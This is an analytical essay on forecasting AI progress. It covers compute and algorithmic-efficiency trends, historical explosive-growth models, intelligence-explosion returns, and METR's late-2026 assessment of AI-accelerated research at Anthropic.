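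Scott Alexander defends the forecast by arguing that the extreme anchors cancel out and that keeping only the medium-horizon network barely changes the result. The critic replies that the reasoning that accepted the nematode-based anchor also produced the middle one. That seems right, since cancelling two bad estimates does not support a third. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy at the time, defends the report more modestly, as a tool for informing a forecast rather than a complete forecast.

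The effect of uncertainty about the threshold depends on how fast effective compute grows. If it grows by a factor of g each year, an error of one order of magnitude in the threshold moves the crossing date by 1/log10(g) years. Covering all 17 orders of magnitude takes 12 years if compute grows 24-fold per year, 22 years if it grows sixfold per year, and 170 years if it grows tenfold per decade.

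Cotra expected better algorithms to lower the computing requirement about tenfold per decade. Ho and colleagues estimate that the computation needed for a given capability has been falling about sixfold every year. Over six years, the computation needed would fall by a factor of 4 at Cotra's rate and 47,000 at Ho's. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) had already suggested a faster rate than Cotra's. It found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a landmark image classifier, fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. At that rate, efficiency doubles every 16 months and rises 23-fold in six years.

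These rates aren't fully comparable because they depend on the level of performance chosen. Larger training runs soon bring even old algorithms up to an easy target, so better algorithms seem to have contributed little, but they seem to have contributed almost everything when the target is hard. According to *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), the choice of target could change Hernandez and Brown's estimate by about a factor of ten.

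Even so, the gap is large enough that a wrong estimate of algorithmic progress could explain much of why Cotra's dates now look late. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten offers a less charitable explanation. If a respectable-sounding date had already been chosen under social pressure, a better estimate would only have led to a change in some other input.

### Two inputs and a thousandfold threshold

Suppose a dangerous capability requires 1,000 times today's effective compute. If computation grows by a factor a each year and efficiency by a factor b, the wait in years is

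t = ln 1000 / ln(a·b).

| Computation | Efficiency | Years to the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 4-fold a year | 6-fold a year | 2.2 |
| 4-fold for one year, then frozen | 6-fold a year | 3.1 |
| Frozen | 6-fold a year | 3.9 |
| 4-fold a year | Frozen | 5.0 |
| Frozen | Frozen | never |

Freezing computation adds only 20 months, because efficiency is the faster-growing of the two inputs. The threshold is invented but realistic in size. Ho and colleagues studied families of Meta's Llama models; within each family, the models share a training recipe and differ only in scale. On average, capability rose by 0.168 units for each unit of the natural logarithm of computation. A thousandfold increase in computation therefore adds 0.168 × ln 1000, or 1.16 units, slightly more than the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

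The sixfold figure comes from the same calculation. Frontier models improved by 0.297 units a year beyond what computation explains, and e^(0.297/0.168) is about 6. They gained 0.55 units a year in total, so if computation stopped growing, progress would continue at a little over half its pace.

Only three model families had enough data, however. Two give efficiency gains of fourfold and fivefold a year, while the third gives 20-fold. With statistical error included, the range is from 1, meaning no gain, to 50. If computation keeps growing fourfold a year, that range puts the crossing between 1.3 and 5 years away. If computation stops growing, the crossing could be 1.8 years away or never happen. The model's forecast is therefore least certain for the case where computation stops growing, which is the forecast people most want from it.

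### Whether efficiency can grow without more computing power

A freeze in computing power could also slow efficiency gains, because some algorithms help only at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a network design that saves 10% of the computation in a small training run but makes a very large run four times as efficient. If companies discover such a design and then train bigger models, some of the measured efficiency gain comes from the extra scale.

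Davidson thinks the distortion is small because companies probably compare each year's algorithms with the previous year's, and scale changes little in a year. In his made-up example, the gain falls from about 3.3-fold to 2.5-fold when computation is held at the earlier year's level. Reducing the sixfold rate in the same proportion, on a logarithmic scale, gives 3.9-fold a year. The wait with frozen computation then rises from 3.9 years to 5.1.

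Small experiments suggest the effect could be larger. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined each year's public training recipe with each year's public text collection, from 2019 to 2025, in runs of up to 10^19 operations. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together they raised efficiency about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. The experiments left out reinforcement learning, which accounts for some of the gap between this rate and sixfold a year. Gains that appear only at large scale may also account for some of it.

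Researchers also need computing power to find better algorithms, since they have to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for research)^0.45.

Halving the computing power for research would cut the speed to 73%. If computing power stayed constant, the formula on its own would predict a constant speed. But companies achieved the sixfold rate while rapidly expanding their experiments. Suppose that discoveries get harder as algorithms improve, and that fourfold annual growth in computing power was just enough to keep the pace steady. With computing power and labour both frozen, efficiency after t years would then be

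(1 + 0.62·t)^2.87.

This gives a fourfold gain in the first year and about 2.5-fold in the second. Reaching a factor of 1,000 takes 16 years instead of 3.9. It is pessimistic to assume that growing computing power alone offset the increasing difficulty of discoveries, and AI systems that do research could add labour even without more chips. Still, a forecaster who freezes one input and leaves the other growing at full speed probably underestimates the wait.

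### Money, power, chips and data

Fourfold annual growth in computing is likely to end because it will become too expensive. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026. That is an annual rate of almost $40 billion, up from $433 million in 2023. OpenAI's spending is growing threefold a year. If Anthropic kept up its pace for the 2.2 years in the example, it would spend about $800 billion a year. After seven and a half years, the annual bill would be more than ten times the world's annual output. Even if hardware became ten times cheaper, the bill would still roughly equal the world's output.

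Physical limits on a single training run are further off. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that electricity, the tightest limit, would allow a run of about 2×10^29 operations by 2030, and that chip production would allow somewhat more. A company that trained with 10^26 operations today and increased this fourfold each year would reach about 2.6×10^28 by the end of 2030, an eighth of that limit. But the company also needs chips and power to run experiments and serve customers, so it could run short of both well before its largest training run reaches the limit.

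Data is harder to place on this scale. Patel and Han's results suggest that much of what people call algorithmic progress comes from better training text, so a shortage of new good text would slow gains in efficiency rather than growth in computing power.

A limit of this kind can delay the threshold only slightly. If computation stopped growing at ten times today's level, efficiency would have to improve 100-fold to make up the rest. At sixfold a year, that would take 2.6 years, five months longer than with no limit.

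Governments or companies could also impose a limit on purpose. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes moving computing power from capabilities research to customers and safety work. Larsen and Dean estimate that capping capabilities research at 15% of computing power from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. Their example company starts with 64% of its computing power in capabilities research. By Tadepalli's formula, cutting that share to 15% would roughly halve the speed of software progress.

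### Training computation as a clock

Cotra's method assumes that AI gets closer to the threshold as companies become able to afford more training computation. Recent models fit this poorly. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* cites estimates of 2×10^25 operations for GPT-4 and 5×10^25 for GPT-5, a 2.5-fold increase, whereas each earlier GPT generation took about 100 times as much computation as the one before. At Ho and colleagues' rate, the 2.5-fold increase accounts for only about 15% of the capability gained between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

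Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, gave stronger evidence on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writing that the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with under 10^26 operations. backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform* that this total includes reinforcement learning. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov notes that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more, since Kaplan said only "most".

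Training GPT-3 took about 10^23 operations in 2020, so 10^26 in 2026 means growth of about threefold a year. Outside estimates of the computation used for Claude had generally been higher. Since the models' abilities are known, a lower figure for computation means algorithms contributed more than outsiders thought. This makes a freeze on computing power look less effective.

The same figures make it hard to estimate how far AI has come in Cotra's units, which assume 2020 algorithms. With six years of sixfold annual gains, 10^26 operations today are equivalent to about 5×10^30. That is far above the lifetime anchor, and at 24-fold annual growth even the evolution anchor would be only seven and a half years away. But Ho and colleagues' range of 1 to 50 for the annual gain puts today's position anywhere from 10^26 to 10^36. This uncertainty of ten orders of magnitude is in addition to the uncertainty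 about the threshold.

As a measure of progress, pretraining loss (how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen) reflects both computation and algorithms but misses reinforcement learning. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives a larger gap for two OpenAI models with similar losses, 127 for GPT-4o and 149 for o3. Loss can also improve faster than capability. According to Radar Digital, METR estimates that OpenAI's loss has fallen four to ten times as fast since the start of 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025, without a matching acceleration in what the models can do.

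Laws that apply only above a fixed amount of training computation have the same problem. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic, which once called 10^26 operations a starting point for regulation, has recommended a threshold of 10^25 since June. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a threshold ten times lower offsets only about 15 months of progress.

Cotra's basic argument, that growing inputs will eventually reach whatever amount is enough, holds if growth stays exponential. If computing power grows more slowly, levels off or stops growing, the argument still holds with a changed date, provided that efficiency keeps improving. The delay could be five months or more than a decade, depending on how much efficiency relies on new computing power. The argument fails if computing power and efficiency both stall or level off before their product reaches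 the threshold. Her original dates are much less secure, because they assumed a rate of algorithmic progress that now looks far too slow. Training computation still helps forecasters judge how much further companies can scale, but they can't predict when a capability will arrive without also knowing how efficiently companies use that computation.

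## Economic history and explosive growth

According to Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), Cotra also defined her threshold, transformative AI, in economic terms, as AI that makes world output grow by 20% to 30% a year, roughly ten times today's rate. World output has never grown that fast, but its growth rate has risen before, from about 0.03% a year in 5000 BC to 0.3% in 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. A curve that continues this acceleration reaches infinity within a few decades.

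### The 1960 population forecast

The best-known curve of this kind appears in *Doomsday*, by von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), electrical engineers at the University of Illinois. They used 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 to calculate that the human population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026, a date that has now passed.

They began with the usual equation dN/dt = a·N, where N is the population and a is its growth rate. If a is constant, growth is exponential. Biologists often let a fall as N rises, because animals compete for food, and this gives the logistic curve that describes fruit flies in a milk bottle. Von Foerster and colleagues argued that people are different because they can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might grow faster. In their fit, a was almost exactly proportional to N, which gives

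dN/dt = a0·N².

This equation implies that 1/N falls by the same amount, a0, every year. Anything that falls by a fixed amount each year reaches zero on a finite date, and when 1/N is zero, N is infinite. If τ is the number of years left, N is proportional to 1/τ, so the population doubles each time the remaining time halves. The fitted formula was

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / τ^0.99,

with an uncertainty of 5.5 years either way in the end date. Its typical error over nearly two thousand years of data was only 7%.

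The next table compares the formula with population figures from Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*.

| Year | Population, formula | Population, actual | Yearly growth over the next decade, formula | Yearly growth over the next decade, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| 1970 | 3.3 billion | 3.7 billion | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 1980 | 4.0 billion | 4.5 billion | 2.4% | 1.8% |
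| 1990 | 5.0 billion | 5.3 billion | – | – |

Shendruk's *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (2026) describes the formula as right until the 1990s, which is true of the total population. But according to Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), the growth rate peaked at 2.1% in 1968, and by 2020 it had halved. For about two decades after the peak, someone who checked only the total would have thought the forecast was on track, even though growth no longer sped up as the population rose. The formula gives 179 billion people for November 2025, a year before its end date. The actual figure is about 8.3 billion, according to TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026).

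Von Foerster and colleagues probably didn't believe their doomsday date. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, calls their paper tongue-in-cheek, and the paper ends by discussing how to hold the population steady. It claims that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years from the data of his time, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. The shrinking error shows that the old growth pattern had lasted, not that the forecast had become more reliable, and it gave no warning that the pattern would break.

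### More people, more ideas

Kremer, an economist, gave the equation a mechanism. He assumed that technology limits population, so that for most of history better farming produced more people rather than richer ones. He also assumed that each person has the same chance of inventing something. Since everyone can use an invention without using it up, twice as many people improve technology twice as fast. If A is the level of technology, p is population and g is research productivity per person, A grows at the rate g·p. Population then grows at the rate

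g·p/(1 − α),

where α measures how strongly output depends on labour. The growth rate is again proportional to the population, as in the 1960 formula.

Kremer tested this on regions that rising seas had cut off from one another around 10,000 BC. By 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, mainland Australia and Tasmania. That is also their order by land area, which he used as a stand-in for their starting populations. If population made no difference, the chance of this exact order would be 1 in 24. The result supports the mechanism, but there are only four regions, and Eurasia may have led because it had better plants and animals to domesticate.

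The same model explains why the pattern ended. Technology eventually improves faster than the population can grow, so incomes rise, and at high incomes people have fewer children. More output then makes people richer instead of increasing the population. Davidson dates this change in developed countries to about 1880.

### A curve for world output

Roodman, then at Open Philanthropy, applied the idea to the value of everything the world produces. His technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), uses estimates back to 10,000 BC and the equation

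growth rate = s·y^B,

where y is world output and s is a constant. If B is 0, growth is exponential. Any B above 0 makes output infinite on a finite date, 1/(B × current growth rate) years away. Roodman estimated B at 0.55. He also added random shocks, such as plagues, to see whether they could prevent the explosion, but almost every simulated future still reached infinity. The median date was 2047.

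He doesn't take the infinity literally, partly because inventions take time to spread. When his model included natural resources that growth uses up, output exploded and then collapsed. He concludes that growth that speeds up as the economy gets larger is unstable and could end in a boom or a crash.

The formula for the end date also shows that the economy is already growing much more slowly than the curve requires. Without the random shocks, an explosion in 2047 with B at 0.55 requires world output to have been growing by about 6.5% a year in 2019. Output had doubled since 2000, an average of 3.7% a year. By 2026 the curve requires nearly 9%. When Roodman checked his model, he found that growth since 1990 had been slower than it predicted, and that output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 had been well above its predictions. As with population, total output stayed near the curve for some time after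 its growth rate had fallen below what the curve requires.

### Separate phases and doubtful data

Economic history can also be described as a series of phases, each with its own constant doubling time. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) fits world output with a sum of four exponentials, with an average error of 1.8%. The best-fitting hyperbola had an error of 10% and reached infinity in 2004. This comparison is biased towards the exponentials, because they have eight adjustable parameters and the hyperbola has at most three.

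Hanson preferred a three-phase model in which each transition could be sudden or gradual. In this model, the transition from hunting to farming was sudden, and the transition to industry was much more gradual.

| Phase | Doubling time of world output |
|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 909 years |
| Industry | 6.3 years |

In this version, the world was still moving towards the 6.3-year doubling time and would be about halfway through the transition in 2020. The doubling that ended in 2019 took 19 years, so the phases did not predict recent growth well either.

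Even if economic growth has come in distinct phases, another acceleration is possible. Hanson used the earlier jumps in growth rate to estimate a future doubling time of one to three weeks. But he had only three jumps, one of which involved the size of animal brains, and the same method put the start of the new phase in 1976 or 1996.

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Garfinkel thinks the Industrial Revolution may have been a one-off change. He found that Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC seem to come from a single speculative paragraph in an older book. The other long population series are little better. *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), from What We Owe the Future, describes the approach behind all six series it considered as "educated guess-work". Output figures have the same problem. Asterisk's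 *GDP We Really Don't Know How Good We Have It* quotes the economic historian Gregory Clark, who called one widely used set of pre-1820 estimates fictions.

Whether population growth appears to accelerate before 1500 can depend on one guess, the population in the year 1. Kremer's table lists 4 million people in 10,000 BC, 170 million in the year 1 and 425 million in 1500. Growth therefore averaged 0.037% a year in the first period and 0.061% in the second, a clear acceleration. If the true population in the year 1 was one and a half times as large, the rates become 0.042% and 0.034%, which means growth slowed.

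In a reply to Garfinkel's *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, Paul Christiano agreed that the figures for the first 1,500 years AD are too noisy to use, but pointed out that the much better data since 1500 show continuous acceleration. Roodman, also replying to Garfinkel, argued that he had mainly tested whether B equals 1, when any B above 0 leads to an explosion. Roodman also accepted that growth may have sped up in episodes, which may all be in the past. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* calls the acceleration story a reasonable but ambiguous fit, which seems fair. Growth clearly sped up between 1500 and 1900, but one slow transition would explain that just as well as a 10,000-year curve does.

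Some economists doubt that productivity grows even exponentially. Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, found that it rises by roughly constant amounts, with the amount increasing around 1650, 1830 and 1930. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, report strong evidence for this across countries and periods. This pattern is a piecewise linear curve with breaks a century or more apart, and extending the latest segment does not show when the next break will come.

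### AI workers as the missing link

Davidson's argument for explosive growth, which he defines as more than 30% a year, doesn't require the old curve to continue. He accepts that the feedback loop broke when richer people stopped having more children. Without advanced AI he expects growth to slow, because a population that grows more slowly supplies fewer new researchers. But if AI systems and robots could do any job more cheaply than people, companies could spend their output on building more workers, and the loop would close again. (A narrower version, in which AI speeds up only AI research, needs far less automation.)

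Ordinary growth models give the same result. Suppose output is A·K^0.4·L^0.6, where A is technology, K is capital and L is labour. Doubling the machines without adding workers raises output by only 32%. If machines can also do the workers' jobs, doubling the machines doubles output. Better technology then raises output further, which pays for more machines and research.

This is a threshold claim, and it would hold even without any of the ancient data, because Davidson can derive it from models designed for growth since 1900. Doubts about the ancient data weaken one argument for it, that the same loop made growth accelerate in the past.

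In the simplest model of full automation, the growth rate is the share of output that people reinvest, divided by the number of years a machine takes to pay for itself. If people reinvest 25% and a machine pays for itself in three years, the economy grows by about 8% a year, before subtracting wear and tear. At the same reinvestment rate, 30% annual growth would require machines to pay for themselves in ten months. Full automation could therefore make growth much faster than it is today without making it explosive, unless better technology also made the machines far cheaper or more productive.

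Davidson thought it more than 30% likely that sufficiently advanced AI arrives this century, and more than a third likely that explosive growth follows if it does, so he put the overall chance of explosive growth above 10%. Economists in a survey he cites were much more sceptical. All of them thought it 90% likely that average growth per person to 2100 would stay below 5% a year, though nobody had asked them to consider advanced AI.

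### Tasks that hold back the rest

Davidson is partly convinced by the objection that a few essential tasks might resist automation. For instance, people may insist on a human carer however good the machines are. He cites a 2017 model by Philippe Aghion and colleagues in which such tasks limit the growth of the whole economy.

Tasks that machines can't do limit output in the economy as they do in coding. If the economy needs every task in fixed proportions and machines take over 90% of the work, output can rise at most tenfold, which is enough for almost nine years of growth at 30% a year. If machines could take over only half the work, output could at most double, which is less than three years of such growth. A bottleneck that rules out endless acceleration could still allow a short period of explosive growth.

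Regulation, the supply of materials and slow physical experiments could also limit growth. Davidson replies that the rewards for removing these obstacles would be huge and that it could be enough for a single country to remove them. He adds that China's economy grew by an average of 9.5% a year between 1979 and 2018. That example is weaker than it looks, because China could copy technology that richer countries already had, whereas an economy growing by 30% a year would soon have to invent its own.

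### American growth in late 2026

The latest US figures show healthy but not explosive growth. Output grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second, according to BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). That is about 1% in three months, whereas explosive growth would need nearly 7%. Quarterly rates are also revised and vary widely. BEA's *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) put third-quarter growth at 3.4%, almost a percentage point lower, and Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, shows a rate of just 0.2% at the end of 2025.

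Even these modest rates may overstate AI's effect on productivity, because building a data centre adds to output whether or not the AI it runs makes anyone more productive.

These figures are evidence against any forecast that growth is already following a hyperbola. They are much weaker evidence against the claim about full automation, because AI has not replaced most workers. Explosive growth in one sector could also be hard to see in national totals at first. Suppose a fully automated sector makes up 1% of the economy and doubles every year while everything else grows by 2%. Total growth is 3% in the first year and just under 4% in the second, but it passes 30% in the seventh.

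If AI progress slows to half speed, the claim that automation will cause explosive growth still holds, but with a later date, provided that no bottleneck prevents the explosion. The claim fails if progress stalls or levels off before machines can do nearly all work. That work includes nursing, building and repairs, whereas METR's time horizons mostly measure software tasks. Even an exact forecast of when AI will complete a year-long programming project therefore wouldn't give a date for explosive growth.

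## AI that speeds up AI research

Explosive growth across the whole economy would need machines that can do nearly all work, but a narrower feedback loop needs only machines that can do AI research. More capable AI systems can write better AI software, which makes AI systems more capable still. If each round of improvement comes sooner than the last, researchers call the result an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI progress keeps accelerating until AI systems far surpass people.

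Forecasters who extend METR's chart choose a curve and then read a date off it. In the argument for an intelligence explosion, the curve's shape instead depends on how much extra research better software makes possible and how much harder each new improvement is to find. Depending on those two quantities, AI that speeds up AI research can produce superexponential, exponential or slowing progress.

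### When each doubling comes sooner

Let S be software efficiency, meaning how much capability developers get from a given amount of computing power, and let L be research effort. In a common model from growth economics,

growth rate of S = k·L^λ/S^β.

Here k is a constant, λ measures how strongly the pace responds to extra effort, and β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. When β is 1, each doubling of efficiency makes the next percentage gain twice as hard.

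While people do the research, L grows because companies hire. Steady growth in S then requires L^λ to rise exactly as fast as S^β, which means that S doubles λ/β times for each doubling of effort. This ratio is the returns to research, r. (It has nothing to do with the early growth rate of a logistic curve, which has the same letter.)

Now suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so L is proportional to S. Replacing L with S, and λ with β·r, gives

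growth rate of S = k·S^(β(r−1)).

Every doubling of S multiplies the growth rate by 2^(β(r−1)), so each doubling takes 2^(β(1−r)) times as long as the one before. Progress accelerates only if r is above 1. It is exponential if r is exactly 1, and if r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, although the doublings never stop.

The next table follows ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold gain in efficiency, with a first doubling of four months and β at 1.

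| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 13% shorter | 1.1 months | 23 months |
| 1 | the same | 4 months | 40 months |
| 0.7 | 23% longer | 26 months | 121 months |

The starting pace matters as well as r. Replacing people with a much larger AI workforce would probably speed up research at once, whatever happened later. If the first doubling took one month instead of four, ten doublings would take 30 months even at r = 0.7, less than the exponential case in the table. Davidson (2026) similarly argues in *Updates from METR report* that automating AI research would make progress much faster even if it didn't keep accelerating. An r below 1 therefore rules out an explosion, but progress could still be very fast for a few years.

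At r = 1.2 the formula reaches infinite efficiency after 31 months. Real software can't do that, because there is a limit to what any program can get out of a given set of chips. This limit only determines how far the explosion goes, though critics sometimes treat it as a refutation. With room for ten doublings, software could improve about a thousandfold in two years, and with room for twenty, it could improve a millionfold in 29 months. Returns do have to fall below 1 before software reaches the limit, so an r measured today may not last. To rule out an explosion this way, a critic would have to show that the limit is close to the level of the first AI systems able to do the research.

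### Estimating r from past progress

Researchers can estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) does this for the case where the stock of chips stays fixed, which it calls a software intelligence explosion. It collects estimates of how quickly efficiency has doubled in different fields.

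| Field | Doubling time of efficiency |
|---|---|
| Running image classifiers, 2012 to 2017 | 15 months |
| Training translation systems | 4 to 6 months |
| Training systems to play Go | 4 months |
| Training systems to play Dota, a video game | 25 days |
| Training language models, 2012 to 2023 | 8 months (5 to 14) |
| Running language models, by cost, since late 2021 | about 3.6 months |

Forethought gives most weight to language models and settles on about six months. The eight-month figure leaves out improvements made after the main training run, while the 3.6-month figure includes cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. Forethought uses the number of human researchers as a proxy for effort and concludes that efficiency has probably grown faster than effort, which means r is probably above 1.

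If efficiency doubles every six months, r equals T/6, where T is the number of months in which research effort doubles. So r is below 1 only if effort has been growing more than fourfold a year, and few workforces grow that fast for long. But researchers have also had far more computing power for experiments every year, which a count of researchers doesn't include.

Suppose, as an example, that the number of researchers doubled each year while their computing power grew fourfold. Tadepalli takes a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that combines the two inputs as labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. By that formula, combined effort doubled 1.45 times a year. Efficiency doubled twice a year, so r for both inputs together is about 1.4. After automation on a fixed stock of chips, only labour can grow, so r must be multiplied by labour's exponent of 0.55. The effective r is then 0.76,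 which is below the threshold of 1 for an explosion, whereas counting researchers alone would have given 2. If efficiency grows sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, the effective r is 0.98, almost exactly at the threshold.

That calculation may put r too low, because it counts only the extra copies of the same researcher that better software allows. Forethought thinks new abilities may have contributed even more to progress than efficiency has. If each doubling of efficiency also made the AI researchers more skilled, so that their useful labour rose 2.5-fold instead of twofold, the effective r would rise from 0.76 back to 1. Past data therefore put r somewhere near 1, and whether it is above or below depends mainly on how much researchers need more chips and how much more a smarter AI researcher can do.

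### Scarce chips and slow training runs

Forethought considers two obstacles to a software intelligence explosion. A fixed stock of chips limits how many experiments can run at once, and training each new generation of AI can take months. Forethought expects both to slow progress but sees a plausible way around them, because with more efficient algorithms, experiments and training runs also need less compute.

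Developers can use a gain in software efficiency to train the same model faster or a better model in the same time, but they can't use all of it for both. Suppose a training run takes 90 days, software efficiency doubles ten times, and developers use five doublings to shorten the run and five to improve the model. The run then takes about three days, with 32 times as much effective compute as before. Training time therefore doesn't have to stop the loop, though shortening it uses up half of the gain in this example.

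The limit on experiments is more serious. In the most extreme version of the sceptics' view, extra research labour barely helps unless computing power also grows faster. Davidson finds a milder view more plausible, that computing power caps progress at several times today's pace. He also takes seriously the possibility that many new algorithms emerge only at larger training scales, which a fixed stock of chips would rule out.

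How much a cap would slow progress depends on β, which has no effect on whether progress accelerates without one. Suppose r is 1.2 and scarce chips prevent AI labour from speeding up discovery more than tenfold for ideas of a given difficulty. If β is 1, research reaches the cap after ten months. Ideas keep getting harder, but extra labour can no longer compensate, so the ten doublings take 53 years instead of 23 months. If β is 0.35, the value used in the earlier calculation for frozen computing power, the cap adds only about two months to a total of 32.

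A sceptic who shows that experiments are a bottleneck therefore also needs to show that ideas get harder quickly. Someone who expects an explosion can't rely on r alone either, because r is above 1 in both cases here.

### What METR found at Anthropic

Until late 2026, most evidence about AI speeding up AI research came from historical averages and the companies' own statements. On 5 November METR published its assessment of Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's method. Over eleven weeks, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training computation, staffing and AI use, and held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

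METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the ECI.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
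| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR offers two explanations for why the figure is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which could make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Many of the benchmarks are also becoming too easy to measure the newest models well.

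Unreleased models also affect the estimate. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, with the old pace before and after it. He thinks the internal models rule this out, and adding the most recent ones raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. METR had dates and scores for these models but did not test them, and Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither asked for nor received access to them.

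METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, but thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. AI could not yet contribute very significantly on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life". Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

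Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, including estimates of algorithmic progress, the analysis of specific bottlenecks, and forecasts. It had the right to redact any non-public information. Mowshowitz infers that METR has a stronger case than it could publish. He may be right, but METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure about it. The redactions are a reason to put less weight on the 80% figure in particular, because the public index measures how fast the models improved and can't show why.

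Bot Mutiny also lists some weaknesses in the process. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. Even so, the assessment is more independent than most of what the public had before. Chan and Huamani (2026) note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that details about AI and its risks have come mainly from the companies themselves.

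### Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold requires Anthropic to observe or expect overall capabilities progress at twice the fastest rate it had sustained before AI contributed much to research. The increase must also be plausibly due to AI automating research, rather than to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

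This threshold is a rate of progress, whereas most thresholds in risk arguments are levels of capability. Whether a company meets it therefore depends on the shape of the progress curve. A less capable system could trigger it during a short burst of progress, even though a very capable system that improved at a constant pace never would.

Anthropic's public risk report in August described the speed-up as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but Anthropic also said the speed-up could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July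 models had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

By November, Anthropic was telling prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks it already has. METR's headline figure makes her view reasonable, but the margin is small. On METR's figures, AI alone accounts for a factor of only about 1.7. Whether Anthropic has met the threshold depends on whether the second condition requires AI to account for the whole doubling or only most of it.

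### From doubled progress to a tenfold speed-up

Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling researchers' speed. Cotra estimates how much more in three steps, each adding an assumption.

Cotra treats capability as the product of training computation and the gains from better software. If training computation keeps growing at its old rate, software has to supply all of the extra progress. Let c be the old growth rate of computation and s that of software. To double the combined rate, c + s, software must grow at c + 2s, which is 2 + c/s times its old rate. If computation grows fourfold a year and software efficiency sixfold, this comes to 2.8. Cotra gives 2.5 to 3, then widens the range to between 2 and 3 because the size and cause of the acceleration are uncertain.

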